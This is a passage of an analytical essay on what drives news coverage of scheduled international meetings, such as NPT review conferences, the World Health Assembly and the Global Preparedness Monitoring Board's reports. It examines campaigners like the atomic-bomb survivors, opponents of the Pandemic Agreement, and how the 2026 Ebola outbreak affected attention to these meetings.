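The comparison probably undercounts articles about biodiversity, because they often name a particular animal or forest and never use the general term. Legagneux and colleagues admit that their search apparently missed much of the attention given to a UN report on the loss of pollinators. They also counted articles on each subject as a whole and gave no separate total for the conferences. The study ends in 2016, six years before governments meeting in Montreal agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. That decision gave biodiversity a simple number of its own, but nobody appears to have counted later articles to see whether coverage rose as a result.

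The biodiversity meetings also differ in form from the climate conferences, as they normally take place every two years and attract far fewer heads of government. These differences could explain why they get less coverage, but it is just as plausible that leaders stay away because the subject is less prominent to begin with. In either case, organisers cannot expect to get a climate conference's coverage by copying its timetable and procedures.

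### Scoring six events

The table scores each event on the six features. Based on news values, a plus means the feature should help coverage, a minus means it should hurt coverage, and ± means it could do either. The total is the number of pluses minus the number of minuses.

| Event | Interval | Length | Rank | Access | Deadline | Headline result | Total | Best evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
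| NPT Review Conference | + five years | − four weeks | − few ministers in 2026 | ± open debate, private bargaining | + fixed last day | − often no agreed text | −1 | Agency stories at the opening and close, 2026 |
| World Health Assembly | − yearly | ± six to nine days | ± ministers and officials | ± open sessions, technical talks | ± many small decisions | − many separate resolutions | −2 | No count known |
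| GPMB report | − roughly yearly | + one day | ± former prime minister | + public report | − none | ± death toll but no decision | 0 | At least a dozen outlets in three days, 2019 |
| Climate COP | − yearly | ± about two weeks | + heads of government | ± briefings, private bargaining | + fixed, often missed | ± clear dispute, long texts | 1 | Share of climate articles up by half in the opening week, Germany |
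| Nuclear Security Summit | ± two years | + two days | + heads of government | ± press centre, controlled access | + second day | + national pledges | 4 | Nearly 7% of US news in its week, 2010 |
| Doomsday Clock | − yearly | + one announcement | ± experts, Nobel laureate | + public event | − none | + one number | 1 | Nearly 12,000 stories, 2023 |

The totals put the events in a believable order, with the summits at the top and the World Health Assembly at the bottom. But the scores are judgements made with the coverage already known, so a good fit was easy to achieve. The totals also give every feature the same weight. The Monitoring Board's report scores only one point below the Doomsday Clock, although the Clock apparently gets far more coverage. A biodiversity conference, with its two-year interval, ministers, long text and fixed closing date, would score 1, the same as a climate conference.

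Six events are too few to find better weights. A simple formula would need seven numbers, one for each feature and one for the coverage an event would get regardless of its design. With more unknowns than events, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the table exactly, including some that make rank decisive and some that make it irrelevant. The table also has no common scale of coverage to fit the weights to, because its last column mixes shares of airtime with numbers of stories and outlets, from different countries and years.

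Studying more meetings would help show which features attract coverage only if those features varied independently, and they rarely do. Governments that invite presidents also keep the meeting short, prepare the results in advance and build a press centre. Leaders may attend partly because they expect coverage, so expected coverage can also affect the design. Comparing the same meeting in different years, such as the climate conferences of 2008 and 2009, avoids some of these problems, but it cannot separate the effect of the leaders' presence at Copenhagen in 2009 from that of the agreement they came to conclude.

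## Campaigners, opponents and specialist reporters who keep a meeting in view

Two similarly designed meetings can get very different coverage if only one of them matters to people who know how to reach reporters. An issue's constituency is the organised people who care about it between meetings and give reporters stories about it, whether they support or oppose a meeting's aims.

### What a constituency gives reporters

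Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, ran a story almost every day on a small nuclear conference in late 2026. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, met in New York from 30 November to 4 December for the treaty's first review conference. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. The Japan Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had invited reporters to a press conference on 12 November with the groups about to travel, so Japanese newsrooms could find out early whom to interview.

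Jiji's first story, *Japan A-Bomb Survivors to Attend Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026), appeared the day before the opening. It was mostly about Hideto Matsuura, 81, whose mother was pregnant with him in Hiroshima when the bomb fell about three kilometres away. The next three stories were *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks* (2026), *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026) and *Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition* (2026). *Hibakusha* is Japanese for the survivors, and Nihon Hidankyo is their national confederation, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. Only the fifth headline, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), was about something governments had done. On the other days, the survivors gave the agency a person to write about and a conflict over Japan's refusal to attend.

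Campaigners did much the same at the NPT Review Conference that spring. They marched to the UN on the Sunday before it opened, when there was no meeting to report. The Malaysian news agency Bernama carried interviews with an 82-year-old survivor from Nagasaki and a 17-year-old "peace messenger" from the same city. The speakers due at the session for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) included the governor of Hiroshima Prefecture and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose local papers would normally cover them anyway. When the conference failed, Hidankyo's secretary-general called the result "simply regrettable" at an online press conference, which Jiji reported in another article, *Hidankyo Regrets as Nuke Nonproliferation Talks Fail* (2026).

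Some campaigners also do part of a reporter's job. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) publishes a bulletin, *NPT News in Review*, during NPT meetings, and its issue of 2 May 2026 gives about 20 pages to the opening debate. In 2010, NGOs invited government representatives to a room at UN headquarters every morning to exchange views (Kanazaki, *Nuclear Weapons Can Be Eliminated*, 2010). Campaigners with such access can probably tell reporters a good deal about talks closed to the press, though from their own point of view.

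### How many people turn up

The climate conferences have by far the largest organised presence. UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) gives the latest final attendance figures, which are for Belém. Slides by Toshinori Yamada of Meiji University give 154 NGOs and 142 states for the 2026 nuclear conference, while Flatoff and Kimball reported 130 states. WHO's *Civil society shapes global health at WHA78* gives the closest comparable figure for the 2025 World Health Assembly.

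| Meeting | Outside organisations | People they sent | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate COP, Belém, 2025 | 1,932 NGOs | 9,433 | 2,452 people from 930 organisations |
| NPT Review Conference, New York, 2026 | 154 NGOs | no count known | no count known |
| World Health Assembly, Geneva, 2025 | more than 60 that made statements with WHO's support | no count known | no count known |

About 12 times as many NGOs went to Belém as to New York. If the groups in New York had averaged just under five people each, as those in Belém did, they would have sent about 750 people. The figure for the Assembly includes foundations and associations. It is a minimum because it leaves out groups that attended without speaking.

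The Assembly is also harder for outsiders to enter. Under WHO's rules for 2024, only groups in "official relations" with WHO could ask to speak in the Assembly's committees, and only on certain agenda items (WHO, 2024). ACTION's *WHA Engagement Guide* (2018), written for health campaigners, warns that it is "very difficult" to engage with the Assembly without accreditation.

Those who do get in made more than 200 statements in 2025, and the trade union federation PSI expected 62 official side events in 2026. But they work on many different subjects. PSI's session before the 2026 Assembly was about the migration of health workers. Manzano Lorenzo and Alonso Ruiz mapped the previous year's side events in *Who Shows Up, Who Decides?* (2025) and found that some hosts kept largely to one area. The NCD Alliance, which campaigns on noncommunicable diseases, co-hosted at least seven events, five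 of them with the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. A reporter at the Assembly can therefore meet many advocates without finding one who wants to talk about pandemics.

Nobody appears to have counted the reporters who specialise in each subject. The 2,452 media staff in Belém must have included camera crews and general correspondents, and the other two meetings have no similar list. Much of the close reporting on nuclear and health diplomacy seems to come from small outlets such as PassBlue and Health Policy Watch. The newsletter Geneva Health Files, which published the essay on side events, tells its readers that following health policy in Geneva is "tough and expensive" and asks them to pay for it. These outlets keep reporting when general newspapers have stopped, but most of their readers presumably already care about the subject.

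Even campaigners and reporters who regularly follow these meetings do not always stay to the end. Fumiyasu Miyano, a reporter for the Chugoku Shimbun, Hiroshima's daily newspaper, attended the two-week NPT preparatory meeting of 2025 and noticed far fewer NGO members and reporters in the second week (Miyano, in *Unbridgeable gap within NPT Preparatory Committee, Part 2*).

### Atomic-bomb survivors and the Japanese press

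The NPT conferences matter more to newspapers in Hiroshima than to those almost anywhere else. *Sympathy for nuclear abolition at midpoint of NPT Review Conference* (Hayashi and Nitta) reports that about 2,000 people travelled from Japan for the opening in 2010, including about 100 from Hiroshima. Hidankyo sent 42 survivors, who visited about 40 schools and other places in and around New York. It also put up some 50 panels about the bombings in the lobby of UN headquarters, where survivors took turns telling visitors what had happened to them (Kanazaki 2010, *NPT Review Conference opens in New York*). About 100 survivors came in all, including those with other groups, and *Hiroshima and Nagasaki at 65* describes a gathering of that size outside Japan as unprecedented.

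The Chugoku Shimbun could report all this as local news. It sent a staff writer to New York, interviewed Hiroshima residents when they came home, and asked survivors what they thought of the outcome the day after the conference ended (Chugoku Shimbun's *A-bomb survivors speak out after NPT Review Conference adopts Final Document* (2010)). Five years later it also sent two of its junior writers, aged 15 and 16, to cover the first week (Niitani and Mizoue, in *Peace Seeds*).

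The paper covers more than the survivors. In 2025 Miyano wrote about a phrase in Japan's draft statement on disarmament education. A similar statement in 2022 had referred to the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons. Diplomats told him that Britain objected to the word "humanitarian", and that Japan dropped it to win the support of at least one nuclear-weapon state. Austria and New Zealand then refused to sign. In Hiroshima the change raised the question of whether the national government was letting the survivors down, but few editors elsewhere would print an article about one adjective.

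American readers may have seen much less. On 2 May 2010, the day before the conference opened, about 10,000 people marched through Manhattan, according to the organisers. Erika Abiko, a campaigner from Hiroshima who took part, told the Chugoku Shimbun it was too bad that the US news media had not covered the march, though she may have missed some reports. Reporters did cover it, at least outside the mainstream press. Global Issues' *NPT Meet Draws Thousands of Anti-Nukes Activists* (2010) quotes an American organiser, the mayor of Nagasaki and a man who was four when the bomb killed his grandmother. The New York Times and the Washington Post were covering the conference itself that week, whether or not they covered the march.

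Evidence that the Japanese press follows the conferences comes mainly from one regional newspaper, one news agency and Akahata, the Communist Party's daily, which has a political interest in the movement. Akahata had a reporter in New York for the ban-treaty conference and covered a side event held by survivors and two other anti-nuclear groups. These sources are too few to show that the conferences are big news throughout Japan, and no count of articles in the national newspapers is known.

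The Japanese delegation has shrunk a great deal since 2010. In 2015 the Japan Council against A and H Bombs brought 1,000 people, and most of that year's marchers were Japanese (Japan Press Weekly's *1,000 Japanese march in NYC, calling for end to nuclear arms* (2015)). In 2026 Hidankyo sent eight members, together with 34 people from consumer cooperatives, according to Washinmura's *Achieving a world without nuclear weapons* (2026). About 300 people marched that year by the same account, while the organiser's figure was more than 200, according to Adnkronos' *Hibakusha Call for Nuclear Weapons Abolition in N.Y* (2026), a Jiji story.

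Age is one reason. A Nagasaki survivor told the 2010 conference that 230,000 survivors remained, down from a peak of 380,000 (United Nations' *Civil Society Presentations* (2010)). Both Matsuura and Jiro Hamasumi, who spoke for Hidankyo in 2026, were still in the womb in August 1945, so no witness to the bombings can be younger. Hidankyo plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to dissolve (Tuoi Tre News' *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (2026)).

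The five-year gap between the treaty's review conferences makes this worse, because a constituency of old people loses many of its members in that time. Setsuko Morita, who was 77 when she went to New York in 2010, said afterwards that she might not be around for the next conference. Sunao Tsuboi, then co-chair of Hidankyo, had seen four review conferences and thought they should take place every year, though his reason was that nuclear problems were changing so quickly.

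### The movement of the 1980s and the ban treaty

All these marches were tiny compared with those of the early 1980s. On 12 June 1982, during a UN special session on disarmament, up to a million people demonstrated in New York against the nuclear arms race. Senji Yamaguchi, a survivor from Nagasaki, addressed the session, and Hamasumi quoted his words, "No more war, no more hibakusha", at the 2026 Review Conference (*Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil's Weapons in NPT Speech* (2026)).

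Most of the demonstrators at the special session were there to demand that Washington and Moscow freeze their arsenals, not because they followed UN diplomacy. In western Europe, demonstrators opposed new American missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, including the ones Europeans had marched against, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. The movement, which had already been shrinking, lost its most urgent demand. Thousands of warheads remained and the NPT still came up for review every five years, but crowds of that size did not return. There appears to be no count showing whether the NPT conferences of 1980 and 1985 benefited from the movement.

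Later campaigners put much of their effort into the ban treaty, which governments adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021. In 2022 the Nuclear Ban Treaty Collaborative, a coalition of American peace groups, complained that the media were acting as if the treaty "does not exist", according to Grossman's *Why Is There More Media Talk About Using Nuclear Weapons*. The coalition was campaigning to get the press to write about the treaty.

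Like David Lowry's complaint about Britain in 2015, this claim comes from people who wanted more coverage, and no known count of articles confirms it. It is plausible for the American press, because the United States has not joined the ban treaty and has no delegation for an American correspondent to follow. Nuclear-weapon states would also rather not discuss the treaty. At the 2026 NPT conference, France said it could not accept any mention of it in the outcome document, according to Yamada, although the final draft still contained a sentence noting the treaty's dates and meetings.

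The complaint is not true of the press in general. Jiji published five stories about this treaty in a week. Japan has not joined it either, but the government's absence is news there because the survivors keep objecting to it.

The campaigners also get more opportunity to speak at the ban treaty's own meetings. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner who wrote a newsletter from the December conference, explained that each subject got a little over an hour, in which NGOs spoke after the governments. The speakers on help for victims included an Indigenous Australian affected by nuclear tests, a representative of Korean atomic-bomb survivors and a victim of French testing in Polynesia. Each of them could have made the local news in a different country, but it is not known whether they did.

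### Opponents of the Pandemic Agreement

No comparable movement supported the World Health Assembly's work on pandemics, but from about 2022 that work had determined opponents. Governments began negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021, and people on social media soon claimed that it would let WHO overrule elected governments.

WHO published the first full draft in February 2023. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, traced how the claim spread that month. The Epoch Times ran a headline saying the Biden administration was negotiating to give WHO "authority over US pandemic policies". The conservative site Gateway Pundit repeated the story, and an Instagram user shared a screenshot of the headline with a comment about "one world gov". In April 2024 a woman in a Facebook video warned that WHO wanted the United States to approve the accord "by this May", and viewers could sign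 a petition to "Defund the WHO" (PolitiFact). The Assembly was due to consider the text that May, so opponents were using the meeting date as a deadline to interest the public.

According to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement”*, several members of Israel's parliament also wrote to the prime minister that same April, arguing that WHO would gain broad powers without the consent of parliament or government.

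News organisations mostly covered these claims in order to correct them. Public, a news site critical of WHO, noted that the Associated Press, Reuters, USA Today and FactCheck had all published articles rejecting the idea that the treaty was a plot. PolitiFact, the German broadcaster DW and others also rejected it, as did Science Feedback's *False claims that pandemic treaty abolishes nations’ sovereignty*. PolitiFact said it checked the posts because Meta's system for combating misinformation had flagged them. Without the opponents, the fact-checkers would have had no reason to write about a draft treaty still under negotiation.

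Some of the opposition had a factual basis. Public pointed out that Article 18 of the draft asked governments to "tackle" false and misleading information. Finch (2024) and other legal scholars, who had advised WHO's leadership, described a "sustained disinformation campaign" based on false claims about sovereignty and the seizure of medical supplies, but they accepted that some of the concerns about speech and intellectual property were legitimate.

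The Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. Annie Lab's *Misinformation spreads as WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* (2025) found that some social media posts then wrongly announced that countries had signed it and that it was already binding. Annie Lab itself says 124 states adopted the text, but that was the number in favour in a committee vote on 19 May, with none against and 11 abstentions.

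The agreement explicitly denies WHO the power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. It will bind only the states that ratify it, and only after 60 have done so. When it was adopted, no state could sign it yet, because governments still had to negotiate an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. States that ratify it take on duties, such as planning how to prevent and detect outbreaks, but most of these are subject to each state's own laws and resources.

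Some corrections therefore went too far in the other direction. AAP FactCheck's *Pandemic Agreement falsehoods resurface following WHO vote* concluded that the agreement "has no effect on a nation's sovereignty and laws". That is right about WHO's powers, but a government that ratifies a treaty accepts legal obligations and may have to change its laws to meet them.

No study appears to have measured how many people the campaign reached. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Resurfaced conspiracy theory falsely claims that a pandemic treaty allows WHO to control US policies* rated the claim's impact as "medium" and noted posts in several languages and from accounts with many followers, but this is only a rough guide to its reach. It is also impossible to say how much of the attention to the 2024 and 2025 Assemblies was due to the opponents. A new treaty after a pandemic that killed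 millions would have made news without them, and so would the American delegation's absence in 2025, the first such absence since WHO's founding.

Still, at least nine news organisations and fact-checking services wrote about the claims, nearly as many as the dozen or so outlets known to have covered the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's warning in 2019. The articles about the treaty came out over more than two years, while those about the 2019 warning came out over three days. The treaty articles were mostly about whether WHO would take control of national policy, so readers may have learned little about whether the world was ready for another pandemic. The supporters' case is harder to turn into a story because, if the treaty works, outbreaks do not spread.

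### Whether the crowd follows the cameras

Campaigners, opponents and specialist reporters may also gather at meetings that already get attention. Carbon Brief's *How delegations at COP climate summits have changed over time* links the growth of the climate conferences to rising international interest in climate action. An NGO with money for one trip a year has good reason to choose a meeting that thousands of journalists attend. Climate news may likewise have prompted some of the protesters in the German newspaper study to demonstrate.

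The nuclear marches fit this explanation fairly well. The large turnout in 2010 came a year after President Obama promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and less than a month after his summit in Washington. The Nagasaki survivor interviewed by Global Issues mentioned Obama when explaining why he hoped the conference would succeed. In 2026, when governments expected little, a few hundred people marched. The opponents of the Pandemic Agreement likewise organised after COVID-19 had made WHO widely known. They had shown no such interest in the Assembly's earlier work on preparedness.

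But attention cannot be the whole explanation. Hidankyo sent people to the ban-treaty conference although American newspapers had shown little interest in the treaty, and Jiji covered the conference largely because Hidankyo was there. Attention and organisation probably increase each other, so it is hard to tell from attendance figures how much coverage a constituency adds.

The ageing of the survivors offers a better test, because their numbers are falling for a reason unrelated to the news. Preparatory meetings for the next NPT conference, due in 2031, begin in Vienna in July 2028. If the Chugoku Shimbun and Jiji cover the conference as closely as before with few or no survivors present, Japanese interest never depended much on survivors making the journey. If Japanese coverage fell sharply without a similar fall elsewhere, that would suggest the survivors had been keeping the conference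 in the news.

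## How a crisis raises and then lowers attention to scheduled meetings

A crisis can draw reporters to a scheduled meeting or take them away from it. Organisers can set a meeting's date and format, and campaigners can bring reporters stories about it, but neither controls what else happens that week. WHO declared an Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, the day before the World Health Assembly opened and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) published its last yearly assessment.

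### The cycle of panic and neglect

The Board published its second report, *A World in Disorder*, on 14 September 2020, when COVID-19 had killed close to a million people. In its press statement, the Board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect" (GPMB, 2020), a phrase Jim Yong Kim had used at the Board's launch to describe how governments act only while a disease threatens them. The Board calculated that the world would need 500 years to spend as much on preparedness as it was then losing to COVID-19.

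The American economist Anthony Downs had described a similar pattern nearly half a century earlier. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article about American interest in the environment, he divided what he called the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first experts worry about a problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. They lose interest as they become discouraged or bored and another problem draws their attention. After that the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though usually more than before the cycle began. The agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of concern often survive.

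The Board described what governments do and Downs described what the public cares about, and either can change without the other. In early 2026, WHO answered "both yes and no" when asked if the world was better prepared than before COVID-19, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. Governments had adopted the Pandemic Agreement and strengthened the International Health Regulations. The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank set up, had awarded more than $1.2 billion in grants. So "neglect" is too strong a word for what governments did after 2020, even if most people had stopped following the subject.

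Downs's account does not fit COVID-19 perfectly either. He thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it themselves, because nothing in their daily lives would remind them of it. In 2020 almost everyone had daily reminders of the pandemic. But the condition does fit the danger of a future pandemic, since nobody is suffering from it yet.

### From the 2020 Assembly to the 2025 report

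The World Health Assembly of May 2020 made news around the world. It met online for two days, and the presidents of China and France and the German chancellor spoke. On the first night, Donald Trump published a letter threatening to end US funding of WHO permanently. Delegates also had to decide whether to ask for an independent evaluation of the international response to the pandemic, which was an easy question to explain. They approved the request without a vote.

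There is no known count of articles about that Assembly, so the size of the rise in coverage is uncertain, but the reasons for it are clearer. Although the Assembly's rules had not changed, the pandemic brought heads of state to the meeting, along with a quarrel between powerful countries and a simple result, all of which usually attract reporters.

COVID-19 also renewed interest in the Board's 2019 report, which the press had stopped covering within about a week. When the Board published its third report in October 2021, it drew attention mainly because of that earlier warning. The South China Morning Post's *Covid-19 lessons not being learned, says global body that predicted pandemic* (2021) did not name the Board in its headline and recounted the 2019 report before the new one. The Board now concluded that there was "scant evidence" of the world learning the right lessons. A reporter could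 hardly have led with that alone, because the Board had said much the same a year earlier.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up for the evaluation that the 2020 Assembly requested, later praised the Board's "prescient alarm". But the panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) dates the warning to October 2019, a month after the Board issued it.

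Little coverage of the next few reports is known. The Brussels Times' *Global watchdog warns of increasing pandemic threat* appears to be about the 2023 report. The Board published its 2025 report at the World Health Summit, a yearly conference in Berlin, and asked for more investment in primary health care and a system to track pandemic risk in real time, according to GPMB's *Global health security hangs in the balance* (2025). CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, covered the 2025 report in *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*, but it also covered the 2019 report and would probably cover the Board in any year.

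These few articles are consistent with falling interest but cannot establish it, because nobody appears to have counted the coverage of each report. Fatigue may also not be the only reason for a decline. In 2019 the Board warned of up to 80 million deaths, but in 2025 it summed up its advice to governments as "care, measure and cooperate", which would make a poor headline even when readers are worried about pandemics.

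### The week of 18 May 2026

Two outbreaks were already in the news when the week began. One was on the cruise ship MV Hondius and involved hantavirus, which can cause severe respiratory illness. William Herkewitz, a Nairobi journalist who writes a weekly global health newsletter, had treated it as minor. A week later he was "gobsmacked" by how far the story had travelled beyond the health press.

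The virus killed three people aboard the ship and was never likely to cause a pandemic. The New York Times reporter Apoorva Mandavilli explained in *Hantavirus, Ebola, COVID* that it is not particularly contagious and tends to fizzle out. The heavy coverage probably had more to do with the setting, a ship full of passengers whom several governments had to get home, than with the danger to anyone else.

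The Ebola outbreak was deadlier. Africa's public health agency confirmed it on Friday 15 May in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. By Saturday the agency had reported 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths, according to the Associated Press explainer *What to know about the Ebola outbreak* (Asadu, 2026). For the same day, WHO reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, but only eight laboratory-confirmed cases there.

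On Sunday 17 May, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm for outbreaks that threaten other countries. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. Two people with no apparent link had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, after travelling from Congo. Eight of the first 13 samples from the affected area were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Ebola epidemics. WHO added that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm.

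| Date in 2026 | Outbreaks | Scheduled events |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 15 May | Africa's public health agency confirms Ebola in Ituri | The NPT Review Conference finishes its third week |
| Sunday 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency | None |
| Monday 18 May | Newsrooms follow up the declaration | The World Health Assembly opens and the Board publishes *A World on the Edge* |
| Friday 22 May | The Ebola outbreak continues to grow | The NPT conference ends without agreement |
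| About 27 May | More than 900 suspected cases and 100 deaths | The Assembly has closed |

Large news organisations reported the Ebola emergency immediately and as a separate story. The US broadcaster PBS carried the Associated Press explainer on the day of the declaration, and the news site Semafor covered it in *Ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency*. On Monday, KFF Health News' *WHO Proclaims Ebola Outbreak Is An International Public Health Emergency* (2026), an American digest of outbreak stories from major news organisations, listed the emergency first, followed by hantavirus updates. The digest dates the declaration to Saturday, but WHO's statement is dated Sunday.

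The Assembly appeared mainly as background to the outbreaks. Even the United Nations' news service, whose job is to report UN meetings, opened its story with Ebola in Central Africa and the evacuation of the cruise ship (UN Geneva's *WHO assembly opens under shadow of Ebola, hantavirus and funding cuts* (2026)). Mandavilli wrote five paragraphs about the outbreaks before mentioning that health officials from around the world had just met in Geneva. But without the outbreaks, she might not have written about the Assembly at all.

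The nuclear conference ended on Friday evening. Its president, Do Hung Viet, began his closing press conference at nine o'clock, according to UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). Several American outlets ran an Associated Press story on the failure to reach consensus, and the Lebanese outlet L'Orient Today covered it in *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026). Jiji Press, the Japanese agency that followed atomic-bomb survivors closely that year, reported the result in three sentences in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

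There are no article counts for that week, so the increase in attention from each event is unknown. The Ebola emergency almost certainly got the most coverage. The evidence is too patchy to say whether the Board's report or the end of the nuclear conference got the second most.

There is also no sign that Ebola reduced coverage of the nuclear conference. The conference's failure was expected and came late on a Friday, so it would have been a minor story in most weeks. Ebola and the NPT may have competed for space in the foreign pages, but different reporters usually cover them, and a health correspondent in Geneva would not have covered Viet's press conference in New York.

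### How the outbreak affected coverage of the Board's report

The Board had arranged to publish its 28-page report alongside the Assembly, when many health reporters would be following events in Geneva. It could not have known that WHO would declare an emergency the day before. GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026) examined six international health emergencies of the past decade and found that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and more damaging. Reporters now had a new example of the danger it described.

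Most of the known articles connected the report to the recent Ebola outbreak. In the United Arab Emirates, The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026) noted that the report had come out a day after the Ebola declaration. Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now* mentioned both outbreaks above its first paragraph. On 22 May, the Indian magazine The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) also began with Ebola. The Brussels Times' *World still remains ill-prepared for pandemic, experts warn* instead opened with COVID-19 and the Ebola epidemic of a decade earlier.

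The report also stayed in the news longer than the 2019 report, with known coverage spanning 12 days compared with seven. On 29 May, 11 days after the launch, the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori used the report and the outbreak to introduce an analysis of Africa's readiness (allAfrica's *Why Africa* (2026)). Only a handful of articles appeared in those 12 days, but one published this late suggests that the outbreak gave writers a reason to return to the report.

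The comparison with 2019 also provides some evidence against the idea that outbreaks draw attention to the Board's reports. The 2019 report also came out during an Ebola emergency in the same part of Congo, and more large outlets are known to have covered it, even though WHO had declared that emergency two months earlier and it was no longer new. But the 2019 report had other advantages, because it was the Board's first and its estimate of the death toll was easy to put in a headline. The news release for the 2026 report contained no such estimate. The 2026 outbreak may have drawn attention to a report that was otherwise less newsworthy, but not enough to make it better known than the 2019 report.

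The outbreak did not make the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board itself well known. Mandavilli referred only to "a new report". She also wrote that mpox vaccines had taken nearly two years to reach low-income countries, even longer than COVID-19 vaccines. The Board had made the same comparison in its news release, so her readers may have learned one of its findings without hearing of the Board. The National and Tomori both described the report as WHO's, a mistake that several outlets had also made in 2019.

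Scientific American covered the Board's report at length and explained that it was the Board's final analysis. The article did not mention the first of the Board's three priorities, which was for governments to set up a permanent independent monitor. During an outbreak, reporters have more reason to say that the world is unprepared than to explain who should check on preparedness afterward.

On balance, the outbreak probably helped the report, because nearly all the known articles about the report drew on the outbreak and some might not have appeared otherwise. This can't be confirmed without knowing how many editors set the report aside that week to make room for Ebola, and a search for articles doesn't show that.

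### The high-level meeting and the October vote

The Ebola outbreak kept growing over the summer. By the end of September it was the second-largest on record, as Madad noted in *Pandemic Promises Meet the Second-Largest Ebola Outbreak on Record* (2026), an account of that month's UN General Assembly for the New York Academy of Sciences. If a crisis reliably drew attention to scheduled meetings, this one should have drawn attention to the UN's high-level meeting on pandemics on 25 September.

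The Board had asked for a UN summit on health security in 2020, and governments had held one high-level meeting on pandemics, in 2023. In *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), the Independent Panel called the declaration from that meeting "important words, not enough material progress". Four days before the second meeting, Cullinan (2026) wrote in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that many leaders had "little appetite for pandemic-proofing" and that other crises seemed to have blunted it. She described the draft declaration as short on practical plans and correctly predicted that the United States would object.

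Governments had planned to approve the declaration by consensus at the meeting, but the United States and a few other countries objected, so the text went back to the General Assembly. WHO nevertheless announced that day, in *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026), that leaders had renewed their commitment to making the world safer.

On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 153 votes to three. The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The other 35 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026), a UN News story republished by Global Issues, reports that the American representative had complained about "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus". The United States also disliked the references to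 the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex.

At the NPT conference in May, the same kind of objection left delegates without a document because they kept to their custom of consensus. In the General Assembly, objections delayed the declaration by 17 days but could not stop it, because the majority was willing to vote. The declaration is not binding, however, and the annex still has to go back to the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

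The UN vote on the pandemic declaration offered reporters a conflict, a clear result and the United States on the losing side, but the known coverage comes mainly from specialist and regional outlets. Arete News, a site devoted to international organisations, published *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). The Nairobi station Capital FM reported the vote in a story that allAfrica also ran as *UN Adopts Pandemic Declaration As U.S., Israel and Argentina Vote Against* (2026). In the Gulf, Times of Oman published *UNGA adopts pandemic declaration with 153 votes in favour* (2026). No story by a large international outlet is known, though a search of newspaper archives might find one.

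This contrast with May suggests that a new emergency draws more attention to scheduled events than an older one that is getting worse. Ebola had killed far more people by October, and both UN News and allAfrica illustrated their stories about the vote with pictures of laboratory workers testing for Ebola, but the outbreak was by then five months old. The delay had also separated the vote from the September meeting, when political leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. By 12 October most of them had gone home, and delegates dealt with the pandemic declaration alongside texts on sea-level rise and racism.

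There is no count of Ebola articles for the autumn, so it is unclear whether interest in the outbreak itself had fallen. Officials continued to cite it. Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026) reported, without a meeting to prompt the story, that on 2 November WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, argued that recent outbreaks made it urgent to complete the Pandemic Agreement. A crisis can apparently keep a negotiation in the news between scheduled meetings while drawing little attention to the meetings themselves.

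### Why the Board is closing

The Board planned one more publication after *A World on the Edge*, a review of what it had learned since 2018. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report* lists the launch for 12:45 on 12 October, the day of the UN vote. That day WHO also announced a plan to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours. The Board could hardly have avoided the clash with the vote, because governments had expected to make a vote unnecessary in September. One subject of the session was how future monitoring could "sustain political attention". It is unclear whether any news organisation covered the launch.

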